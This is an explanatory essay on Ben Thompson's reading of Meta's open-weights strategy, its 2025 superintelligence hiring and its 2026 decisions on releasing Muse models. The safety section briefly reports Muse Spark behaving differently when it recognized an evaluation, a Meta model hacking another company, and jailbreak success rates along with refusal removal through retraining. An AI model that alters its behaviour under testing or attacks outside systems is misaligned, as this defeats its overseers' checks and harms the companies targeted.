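# Ben Thompson on Meta's 2025 superintelligence push and its changing open-source policy

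## Why Thompson thought Meta should give its models away

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes Stratechery, a newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies. He started it in 2013 and has worked on it full-time since 2014, after jobs at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. According to his *About* page, he publishes one free Article and three subscriber-only Updates a week, and owns no individual shares in the companies he covers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave him long interviews in 2021, 2022 and April 2025.

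Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns almost all its revenue from advertising. Since 2023 it has built large language models under the name Llama. The first went to researchers under a non-commercial licence and soon leaked. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with permission for commercial use, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. All have open weights, meaning that anyone who accepts the licence may download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and adjust it. A company with a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and charges for each request. Meta calls Llama "open source". Thompson tends to write "open weights" or "open(ish)", because the developers of such models usually don't release the training data.

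### Aggregation Theory

Thompson's view of Meta goes back to *Aggregation Theory*, a 2015 Stratechery article that divides consumer markets into suppliers, distributors and users. Before the internet, distribution was expensive, and distributors profited by controlling supply. A newspaper controlled printing and delivery in its city, so it could also hire the writers and sell the advertising. The internet made distributing digital goods free and eliminated transaction costs, so a company could reach every user directly. The company with the best service attracted the most users, suppliers followed them, and the added supply improved the service further. Suppliers became interchangeable, and the profit went to whoever controlled demand.

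In 2017 Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* turned the idea into a three-part test. An aggregator deals directly with its users, pays nothing extra to serve another user, and spends less to win each new user as it grows. Thompson put Facebook and Google in a class above the rest because they also took on suppliers and advertisers at no marginal cost. Facebook had a further advantage because its users were also its suppliers, making content for free to which Facebook had exclusive access.

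### The case for free models

Thompson applied this to AI in a free Stratechery Update in May 2023, two months before Llama 2. A leaked memo, allegedly from inside Google, had claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors, because free models were quickly catching up. Thompson answered that a moat depends on the business model. Companies that sell AI through the cloud compete on small differences in capability, but Meta, he wrote, "isn't selling its capabilities". It sells a place to post content and look at other people's. If free tools helped people make more pictures, videos and text, much of the output would end up on Facebook and Instagram, whoever had built the tools. Meta therefore needed good models to be widely available, even if it did not own the best ones.

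Strategists call this commoditizing a complement. A complement is a product people use alongside yours, and when its price falls, demand and profit tend to shift to your product. Here the complement is content creation, and Meta's product is the audience. A free model also lowers the price OpenAI and other sellers can charge. In *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, Matt Rickard lists both motives, promoting a complement and reducing a competitor's moat, among seven reasons companies open-source their software.

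Thompson saw that other large companies would take advantage of Meta's models. Apple could run them on its own chips, which bothered him little, since people would still post the results on Instagram. He was more concerned that Amazon could rent them out through its cloud, with little benefit to Meta and some to Meta's future competitors. He suggested a licence that kept the big cloud companies from reselling the models. Llama 2 came with a similar restriction. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) noted that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he wanted a share of the revenue when Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama, though he did not know how significant that revenue would be.

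Thompson makes the argument most fully in Stratechery's *Meta and Open*, written that same month, a few days after Llama 3 came out. He begins by asking what market Meta is in. People use many online services at once, so the only scarce thing those services compete for is time and attention. Meta's advantage is that it already has so much of both, and a rival doesn't gain any of it by downloading Llama.

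He then offers two precedents. In 2011 Facebook could not match Google's scale in data centers, so it published its designs through the Open Compute Project. Manufacturers standardized on them, volumes rose and prices fell, and Zuckerberg says Meta saved billions of dollars. If outsiders found ways to run Llama 10% more cheaply, the savings could again reach billions. The other precedent is Android, which Google gave away so that no other company could stand between it and its users. Google still pays Apple around $20 billion a year for default placement on about 30% of the world's smartphones, and Thompson thinks it would pay far more without Android. Apple had already badly hurt Meta's advertising by restricting tracking across apps, and a free model could help prevent a few AI companies from gaining similar power over Meta. On this reasoning Meta did not need the best model, and Thompson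 wrote that it would "achieve its strategic goals as long as a closed model doesn't win".

That left the cost. Later in April 2024 a higher spending forecast sent Meta's shares down by as much as 16%, and Thompson, in Stratechery's *Meta and Reasonable Doubt*, had some sympathy with the sceptics. By October he had changed his mind. Stratechery's *Meta’s AI Abundance* explains how Meta's own products would pay for the models:

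- An advertiser would supply a goal and some brand guidelines. Meta's system would generate any number of ads, show them to real people and keep the ones that raised revenue.
- AI agents would answer customers' messages on behalf of businesses. Ads that open a chat had done well in Thailand and Vietnam, where firms could afford staff to reply.
- Generated posts would fill the feed, and software would recognize the items in any photo and link them to a shop.

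Thompson also thought companies with less obvious uses for AI might give up training their own models and license Llama, so that Meta "ends up being subsidized". This is his only argument in which Meta makes money from the model itself, and it works only because Llama was not completely free.

Then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an open-weights model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on the market. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost $5.576 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Technology shares fell sharply. In the *DeepSeek FAQ*, published on Stratechery on January 27, 2025, Thompson called Meta "the biggest winner of all", because the cost of running models had been a large obstacle to the plans he had described in October. If AI became nearly free, products and distribution would matter most, and the big consumer companies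 already had both. He also explained distillation, which let other developers benefit from the leading labs' spending by training their models on the outputs of stronger ones.

*DeepSeek Don't Panic*, a commentary from the same weeks, gave a less flattering reading. It argued that Meta gained more than OpenAI or Google only because it needed the help more, since after all its spending it reportedly had an unreleased model worse than DeepSeek's. It added that Meta had helped China catch up by giving Llama away. Both readings can be right, because cheap models from elsewhere help Meta's advertising business but hurt the standing of its AI laboratory.

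### The April 2025 interview

Thompson met Zuckerberg at Meta's headquarters in late April 2025, the day before LlamaCon, a new conference for developers who build with Llama. Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* opens with Facebook's earlier efforts to become a platform for other companies' software. Most of those efforts had ended or shrunk. Zuckerberg blamed Apple's rules for much of that and said the experience was partly why he wanted AI to be open.

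That week Meta announced the Llama API, a paid service that let developers use Llama on Meta's own servers. Zuckerberg called it a "reference implementation". Some outside hosts had introduced bugs when they set up Llama 4, others compressed the models to save money, and developers could not easily tell what they were getting. Meta would charge roughly its cost of capital. Thompson doubted that a service at that price would stay small, and asked what Meta would do if a customer's use grew quickly. Zuckerberg said the company hadn't thought that through much.

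Zuckerberg did not want a big API business because of the opportunity cost of compute. A chip being used to answer a developer's request cannot also be used to recommend Instagram videos, and Zuckerberg said extra chips had always earned Meta more in recommendations and advertising. Thompson replied that he had defended Meta's lack of an API for the same reason. Thompson's claim that free models cost Meta no sales therefore needs qualifying. Meta does give up some revenue, but it has a better use for the chips as long as they are scarce and advertising earns more.

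Meta pays the cost of training a model only once, however many people use it. Thompson said this was why investors liked the idea of an API. He had thought six months earlier that other companies that benefited from Llama might plausibly subsidize it, and he asked whether they might help pay. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had talked to some, but "so far it hasn't come together". Companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama had started their own models instead. He thought some would drop out as training runs grew, but his budget assumed that Meta would pay for everything.

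Thompson's own thesis left open what Meta gained by giving Llama away. With Open Compute, hardware makers built to Meta's designs and Meta bought cheaper hardware. Thompson asked Zuckerberg what the equivalent benefit was for Llama: "Is it just a branding thing?" Or was it that researchers liked it? Zuckerberg replied, "The decision to open source is downstream from the decision to build it". Meta needed models that suited its own services, and publishing them came afterwards. He described four opportunities: better ads, more engaging feeds, business messaging, and new products such as the Meta AI assistant. Success in two or three, he said, would leave Meta in good shape even with the massive cost of training. But these are all reasons to build a model, and Meta could pursue all four without releasing it.

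Zuckerberg comes closer to an answer near the end, while discussing whether Meta still wants to be a platform. The more developers use Llama, he said, the more Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, "optimizes for Llama", which lowers Meta's own costs. This is the same mechanism as Open Compute. It is plausible, but he gave no figure for the savings, and models may not standardize an industry the way server designs do. Patel raised that objection in his own interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*, which came out the same week. He said developers could easily move their software from DeepSeek to Llama, and Llama's own architecture had changed between versions 3 and 4. Zuckerberg answered by talking about the values and security risks that models from other countries might carry, which is a separate issue from Meta's costs.

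### Profit and the public good

Before he asked about the payoff, Thompson told Zuckerberg that as an observer of the industry he was "really quite grateful" for Meta's openness, which had overcome a "misplaced reticence" about making models widely available. This argument is about the public good, so it could hold even if Meta lost money on every Llama it released. Thompson had made it at more length in the *DeepSeek FAQ*. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and six years later anyone could download a far stronger model. Thompson wondered how much innovation the caution had prevented. He said he understood the worry about catastrophe, but he thought nobody could stop the technology, and he wanted "more AIs in the world, not an unaccountable board ruling all of us".

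Thompson acknowledged that the commercial argument is narrower. In the April 2024 Stratechery article, he wrote that Meta was not taking "some sort of philosophical stand" and would be open where that made its investment go further or handicapped a competitor. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* likewise attributed Meta's policy mainly to shareholder value. Zuckerberg gave both commercial and public-interest reasons. He told Patel in 2024 that one institution with far stronger AI than everyone else could be as dangerous as AI in everyone's hands. In the same conversation, he declined to promise that Meta would release everything it built, a reservation he repeated more prominently in a July 2025 memo. The public might keep benefiting from free models long after Meta stopped profiting from them, and the commercial argument would then give Meta no reason to keep releasing them.

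### How the thesis could fail

Zuckerberg himself described one way, also in 2024. The model might turn out to be "more of the product itself", and giving it away would then mean "commoditizing yourself". He did not think Meta was in that position. It would be if people chose an assistant for the quality of its answers and spent their time using it. Thompson had already noticed OpenAI heading that way, and wrote in the *DeepSeek FAQ* that ChatGPT had made it an "accidental consumer tech company". Free models do much less harm to a company that can sell subscriptions or show ads to hundreds of millions of users than to one that sells access to its own models. When Thompson suggested in the interview that for many people AI simply meant ChatGPT, Zuckerberg pointed to the roughly one billion who used Meta AI each month, mostly inside WhatsApp.

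Running costs are another weakness in Thompson's argument. Aggregation Theory assumes that serving one more user costs nothing, but every answer from a large model uses computing power. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* includes a passage from early 2025 that concludes, "The era of Aggregation Theory is behind us." Thompson had conceded in October 2024 that AI might permanently raise Meta's cost of revenue. DeepSeek's efficiency made him more hopeful, and in a follow-up he considered the possibility that AI could have no marginal cost.

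DeepSeek also raised a harder problem. If Meta gains whenever good free models are plentiful, it gains just as much when somebody else pays for them. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta needed models of particular sizes and speeds, and that he doubted other companies would stay open if Meta stopped. His example was Android, which had become "more and more closed". Thompson had used Android to show why giving software away made sense for its owner, while Zuckerberg's example shows the risk to everyone who depends on that software.

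Thompson's argument required only a model good enough to stop a closed one from winning, but Zuckerberg was aiming higher. On an earnings call in January 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his weblog, Zuckerberg said that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". Meta would have to recover the extra cost of leading through its own products.

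## Llama 4, Scale AI and the hiring spree

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, April 5, 2025, but it did not lead the field. The family had three models, each a "mixture of experts", which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each fragment of text. As a result, only a small share of the model's parameters is active at any moment.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
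|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, reviewed the release in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025). He thought the benchmark scores were solid, though independent tests were mixed and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already outclassed the unfinished Behemoth. His larger complaint was that Meta had forgotten the hobbyists and academics who had made Llama popular. Their machines have little memory, and a mixture-of-experts model saves computation but still has to fit entirely in memory.

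The leaderboard dispute did more damage. On LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, but an unreleased "experimental chat version" had earned it. People who tried the public Maverick noticed that it behaved quite differently. Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but Interconnects still called the results "fake". Developers could learn little from the score about the model they could download.

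Behemoth never recovered. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, said Meta had delayed its flagship. Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave four likely causes:

- To save memory, Meta had Behemoth read text in fixed blocks. The start of each block had little access to what came before, which hurts a model that must reason through a long chain of steps. Meta lacked the tests to catch this.
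- During training, each expert picked the fragments of text it would handle, which spread the work evenly. A model in use produces one fragment at a time, so the experts have few to pick from. Meta changed the method partway through, and the result was worse than if it had used the second method from the start.
- Meta also switched from public data to its own web crawler during the run, and struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates.
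- Research teams pulled in different directions, and nobody had the authority to choose between them.

More chips would not have fixed any of these problems. If the diagnosis is right, Meta most urgently needed people who had trained such models before, and someone to lead them.

### Scale AI and the new laboratory

Zuckerberg started asking for advice that same month. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells how he messaged Alexandr Wang, the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, and talked to him for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start again from scratch.

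In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion (early reports said $14.8 billion) for 49% of Scale, and Wang, then 28, joined Meta. Scale manages about 100,000 contractors who create and label training data, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), and Meta's shares in it carry no votes. Google and OpenAI were also customers, and Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* reported that Scale expected both to leave for fear that Meta would learn from how they used the service. Meta promised to spend much more with Scale, but the purchase would probably still shrink Scale's business.

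That makes the price hard to explain as an ordinary investment. In *Hackquisitions & Hackquihires*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Meta was paying first for Wang, then for some of his top employees, and last for the stake. Patel and colleagues saw more value in Scale itself. Bad data had contributed to Behemoth's failure, and Scale's research group specialized in testing models, where Meta was also weak. Neither account settles whether Meta could have hired people with the same skills for less.

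Meta next pursued Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who ran Safe Superintelligence, a startup he had founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Spyglass' *No Deal is Safe as Meta Furiously Goes After Superintelligence* recounts that Meta had tried to buy the startup, which investors valued at $32 billion. Sutskever had refused. Huang and Weinberg reported in *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* that Meta also discussed buying out part of the two men's venture fund. Both men joined Meta. Sutskever confirmed Gross's departure, and Meta gained a stake in the fund, according to Calcalist's *I expect miracles*.

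Meta then hired researchers, including four from OpenAI whom Bloomberg's Gurman and Wagner (2025) named on June 28: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. On June 30 Zuckerberg told employees that he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs (*The $70 Billion Question*, 2025). Spyglass' *Meta's Great AI Reboot* counts seven researchers from OpenAI among the first eleven, along with two from Google and one each from Anthropic and the startup Sesame. Zuckerberg wanted models at the frontier "in the next year or so".

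### What Meta offered

Who joined Meta is undisputed, but what it offered them is less certain. Siegler's *Meta's $10B+ AI Reset* quotes at length from a New York Times report that Meta had offered dozens of researchers packages of seven to nine figures, and that some had accepted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering his staff $100 million each. He had an interest in how his employees saw those offers, and Siegler wondered whether the number was exaggeration, conflation or brinkmanship.

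Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, and gave a general range of $200 million to $300 million. They also said leaders at OpenAI had turned down offers of a billion dollars. In *Can Meta Buy the Future of AI?*, Siegler disputed the significance of such figures, writing that nobody had yet accepted the reported $300 million and that the people who had left OpenAI for Meta had reportedly taken less. Both accounts could be accurate, since one describes offers and the other describes acceptances. Several outlets reported nine-figure offers, and those reports are probably right. The claim that researchers were routinely signing for $300 million in mid-2025 is much weaker. Even a refused offer can hurt a competitor that has to raise pay to keep its staff.

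### Thompson's reading

Thompson's June 2025 article returned to his January 2023 question of whether AI helps or threatens each of the five largest technology companies. He used the business scholar Clayton Christensen's distinction between sustaining technologies, which strengthen a company's existing business, and disruptive ones, which undermine it. Thompson rated AI disruptive for Google because a chatbot's answer leaves less room for the search ads that earn Google its money. He kept Meta's rating as "Sustaining" because AI would improve its feeds and ads, as he had argued in October 2024. Earlier in June, he had used the phrase "AI as Sustaining Innovation" in the title of an Update on the Scale deal.

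Thompson concluded from the "seeming speed and desperation" of the hiring that he had underrated the threat to Meta's core business. Chatbots were taking more and more of the attention that Meta depends on. Even if people chose Meta's own assistant, they would spend less time in the formats where Meta sells ads most easily. He did expect Meta to make money from a chatbot more readily than Google could, because nobody expects Meta to be objective.

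That inference is shaky because the hiring shows only that Zuckerberg felt threatened, and he may have been wrong. Thompson's other reason was that a company with so much to gain from AI must also have a lot to lose by failing at it. This is true only if someone else gets those gains and takes Meta's users too. ChatGPT was the obvious candidate, and Thompson thought it had already won the consumer market.

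The rating and the admission are compatible because Christensen's distinction concerns whether a technology suits a company's business, and a company can still execute badly on one that does. Thompson thought Meta was executing badly. His main impression from the April interview was that Meta lacked direction, and he felt he had more ideas than Zuckerberg about what generative AI could do for the business. He even thought Zuckerberg's remarks on an earnings call two days later had "clearly evolved" from their conversation. Some of the researchers who turned Meta down similarly told the Journal that the plan for superintelligence was vague.

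Even so, he praised Zuckerberg for implicitly admitting the problem and acting on it, and wished Apple would do the same. He expected Wang to bring knowledge of the leading models, Friedman to manage the team and Gross to handle products. Thompson knew Friedman and Gross from his own work. Sharp Tech called them "frequent Stratechery guests", and their Stratechery interviews began in October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. This familiarity made him well placed to judge them, though perhaps also inclined to be generous.

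### Build or wait

Thompson took seriously the case that Meta was wasting its money. Meta has no cloud business through which to rent out its models, and it benefits from AI that other companies build. For example, many ChatGPT users who turned their photos into Studio Ghibli-style cartoons posted them on Meta's services. This fit his old argument about free tools, and it suggested that Meta could let other companies build the models.

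His answer was that nobody knew how capable these models would become. The argument has four cases:

| | Meta builds | Meta waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is attainable** | Meta may get its own, if the effort succeeds | Whoever has it won't share, and "Meta is MySpace" |
| **It is not attainable** | Meta has paid for models it could have used cheaply | Meta uses other companies' models and keeps the money |

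MySpace was the leading social network until Facebook overtook it. Since being overtaken is so much worse than wasting money, Thompson thought waiting to see amounted to "waiting-and-hoping".

Whether building superintelligence is worthwhile for Meta depends partly on the probability, *p*, that someone else builds it and withholds it. Let *q* be the amount by which Meta's spending raises its chance of having its own, *V* what Meta would lose without it, and *C* the net cost of trying. Building is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *V* is greater than *C*. Meta's market value in June 2025 was about $1.75 trillion, and using that as *V* assumes Meta would lose its entire value.

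On those terms the Scale deal looks cheap, because *p* × *q* has to exceed only 0.8% to justify it. But no one thinks a stake in a data-labelling company produces superintelligence, and the rest of the programme costs far more. Zuckerberg recalled discussing a cheque of "$100 billion or $200 billion" in late 2025, a figure Witman describes as off the cuff. If spending on that scale raised Meta's chances by 25 percentage points, *p* would have to exceed 23% to justify $100 billion and 46% to justify $200 billion.

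The bet could be easier to justify because data centers would keep much of their value even if superintelligence never arrived. Meta could use the chips for recommendations and advertising, and better models would improve the ads as well. In early 2025 the company said most of its capital spending supported the core business. But the top left cell of the table does not show the possibility that Meta builds, fails and loses its users anyway. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, seems to have had failure in mind when she warned Wang that it would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

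People inside Meta disagreed about *p*. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was saying in June 2025 that large language models would not scale to superintelligence. Thompson put a low probability on the most dire predictions about AI. By November 2026 Wang was saying that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). Wang's job gives him a reason to say that. But that same month AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the half of the table where superintelligence is attainable is now much easier to believe than when Thompson wrote.

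The premise that the winner won't share is more doubtful. Frontier labs make money by selling access to their models, and if several reach a similar level, each has a reason to sell before the others do. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded in spring 2026, Friedman, then working at Meta, praised Anthropic's Opus model, which he had been trying in a personal agent at home. But he also said that every lab's main project was to automate its own research. A lab that succeeded might gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling it, as Thompson's premise assumes. Thompson also allowed for the opposite in his article, that China might turn both chips and AI into cheap commodities, which would benefit the big technology companies most.

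So the argument supports buying some insurance, but it doesn't show how much to pay or which policy to buy. A large enough *V* would justify almost any sum. The argument also leaves out options between building and waiting. Microsoft had partnered with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and Thompson advised Apple to work with OpenAI or else buy the French developer Mistral. Patel and colleagues say Meta also looked for a shortcut of this kind, making offers for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, another young AI lab, but both turned it down.

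A better case for Meta's spending doesn't depend on achieving superintelligence. If ordinary chatbots take enough attention from Instagram, Meta needs a good one of its own, and depending on a competitor's model would be risky. That danger was already visible in 2025. But Meta could respond to it with a competitive assistant, which may cost much less than a race to the frontier.

### Other readings

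Evans first noted that the Scale deal cost less than 1% of Meta's market value, while WhatsApp had cost about 10% in 2014. A week later, Evans (2025) added up the other acquisitions Meta had reportedly discussed and found that together they would still cost less than 10%. He thought Zuckerberg would do whatever it took to avoid BlackBerry's fate. These percentages show that Meta could afford the deals, but they leave out the data centers. Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. The 2026 spending alone would be about 8% of Meta's market value in June 2025.

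Evans's other point is harder to reconcile with Thompson's. Zuckerberg bought Instagram and WhatsApp because each was winning a market where the winner takes nearly everything. Evans saw no such effect in generative AI, where the only barriers to entry seemed to be capital and perhaps access to training data, so Meta could buy its way back in. But if no company can shut out its rivals, Meta could also wait with less risk of becoming another MySpace.

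Patel and colleagues argued that Meta had put too little into the two things that matter, talent and compute. They traced the shock to DeepSeek, which had taken Meta's lead in open-weights models. They described a one-gigawatt training cluster in Ohio, a larger one under construction in Louisiana, and data centers in tents, which Meta could put up faster than buildings. More compute would also help Meta hire, since researchers want to work where they can get chips. This is a good account of how Meta could catch up, but it assumes that Meta should try, and Thompson was asking whether it should.

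Sceptics doubted that money could buy what Meta lacked. *Meta's "AI superintelligence" effort sounds just like its failed "metaverse"* (Orland, 2025) compared the new laboratory to Zuckerberg's previous grand project, the metaverse. By Evans's estimate, Meta had spent close to $100 billion on virtual and augmented reality with little to show for it. Siegler asked what Meta was getting from Scale, which did not build language models. He also thought it a bad sign that the people who knew the field best were turning down extraordinary sums from Meta to stay elsewhere.

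The hires' later record partly supports each side. Some left for OpenAI within weeks. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork before Meta made him chief AI scientist. Meta replied that he had been a leader of the lab from the beginning. Friedman and Gross were still at Meta in spring 2026, though Gross, whom Thompson had expected to work on products, was responsible for compute strategy. That September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers in the industry, had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

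In July 2025 Siegler thought that spending huge sums quickly might be enough for Meta to catch up. He took that back in 2026 in *Maybe You Can't Just Throw Money at AI*. By August 2026, in *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, he was impressed by how fast Meta had got back near the frontier, but still doubted that it could make an AI product people wanted to use.

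## Should Meta release its strongest models?

Once the new laboratory had produced its first models, Meta had to decide whether to keep giving away its best models. By October 2026 it had chosen to release a strong model and keep a stronger one for itself.

### How the policy changed

In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, a letter published on July 23, 2024, Zuckerberg (2024) argued for openness and presented Llama 3.1 405B as "the first frontier-level open source AI model". He also argued that year that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), because Meta did not depend on selling access to models.

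Zuckerberg was more guarded in a July 30, 2025 memo about "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves each person's own goals. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted his warning that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When an analyst asked him about this on an earnings call the same day, he answered, "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," and added that Meta had never released everything, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* In 2024 he had declined to promise that Meta would release everything, but the company did release its largest model that year. Since the memo, it has kept its best models closed.

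| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights, Meta's Llama licence |
| April 8, 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed, used in the Meta AI assistant |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with paid access for developers |
| August 10, 2026 | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| September 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced on the weights |
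| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Open weights, Muse Model License |

Two days before Muse Spark came out, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually open versions of its new models. It would first hold back some pieces and check that the release added no new level of safety risk. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised "new open source models" in the Muse family, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported.

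Zuckerberg returned to the subject on August 10, 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*. He also suggested that Meta might give governments copies of models partway through training. Meta released Glimmer that day and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released those weights nine weeks later.

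Muse Spark Open is that model with extra safety training. Its licence allows commercial use but is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Under the terms set out in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software for free, as long as they display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

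Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to offer good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson also connects the release of Muse Spark Open with the European AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but this probably explains little. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that it ends at about the level where frontier models begin. It could help Glimmer, but it offers almost no benefit to a company deciding whether to open its best model.

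### The case for withholding

If someone finds a way to misuse a closed model, Meta can patch the weakness, ban the user or take the model offline. Meta can't do any of this once people have downloaded an open model's weights, and anyone with the ability to retrain the model can train it to stop refusing requests.

Meta's own testing shows how much its safeguards depend on that control. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. Meta's safety teams could not rule out that a public release without safeguards would materially help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta lowered the rating by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring suspicious users over time. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model. The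 refusal rates, 98% and 99.4% on two chemical and biological tests, were also measured on the complete system that Meta operates, which a downloaded copy would not include.

Refusals can also fail without any retraining. In Meta's tests, an automated attacker conversing over several turns got Muse Spark to break content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open more safety training, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports strong safeguards in every category measured. The announcement also recommends software for retraining the model, but it does not mention testing what happens when somebody uses that software to remove the refusals, which is the most important test for open weights.

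Safety tests can also be wrong. When the outside group Apollo Research tested Muse Spark, it found that the model recognized evaluations more often than any other it had seen. Meta later found that this had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. That is fairly reassuring for a closed product, because Meta can act on later evidence, but a company that publishes a model's weights has to rely on the evidence it collected beforehand.

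Meta's procedures only partly reflect this difference. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets rules for handling catastrophic risks, requires staff to consider the planned form of release when they assess a model, and to promptly update the public safety report when a closed model becomes open. Yet Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open with a shorter "model card" and said the full evaluation report would come soon. Outside researchers who find a problem in that report will be too late to stop the release. Either the chief AI officer, Wang, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom Wang supervises, can approve a model. Meta's internal governance staff and its board have oversight, but Wang is responsible for both building the models and judging whether they are safe to release.

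Another worry is what a capable model might do by itself. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, pointed out that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. After such an incident, an operator can shut down its own system but not other people's copies.

The best reply is that dangerous open models already exist, so a new release should be judged by how much danger it adds. In Meta's April report, the company's safety teams compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of high-risk weapons-related capabilities. The strongest open model beat Muse Spark on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and tied with it on carrying out an operation, at 92.0. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. Releasing Muse Spark that month would have added some risk in chemistry and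 perhaps little elsewhere.

The same reasoning also reduces the benefit of release, because people who want a free coding model already had good options. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", but wrote that without it and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, although Meta's model came first among the models listed on a test of tool use.

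So the safety case for withholding a model is strong if it is ahead of every open model and much weaker if it trails them. Releasing a leading model would bring both more danger and more benefit, but only release is irreversible, and a few months' delay would do far less harm than a catastrophe. That favours something close to Meta's present policy, provided that Meta tests each model with its refusals removed and publishes the results before releasing it.

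Zuckerberg's own plans could narrow the gap between closed and open models. He wants personal agents to have a private mode in which, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him, "even Meta or any other service provider cannot see" a person's information. That would protect users but also make it harder to monitor people trying to build a weapon.

Meta also has a commercial reason to withhold its strongest models. Rivals can study an open model, adapt it and sell it. That mattered little when Meta sold no access to its models, but it began selling access in July 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, and presented Muse Spark as a cheaper alternative to rival models. A cloud company that hosts the same weights now competes with Meta for those customers. The $20 million threshold in the licence limits the damage, but also shows that Zuckerberg's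 2024 argument about revenue no longer fully holds.

### Thompson's case for opening Muse

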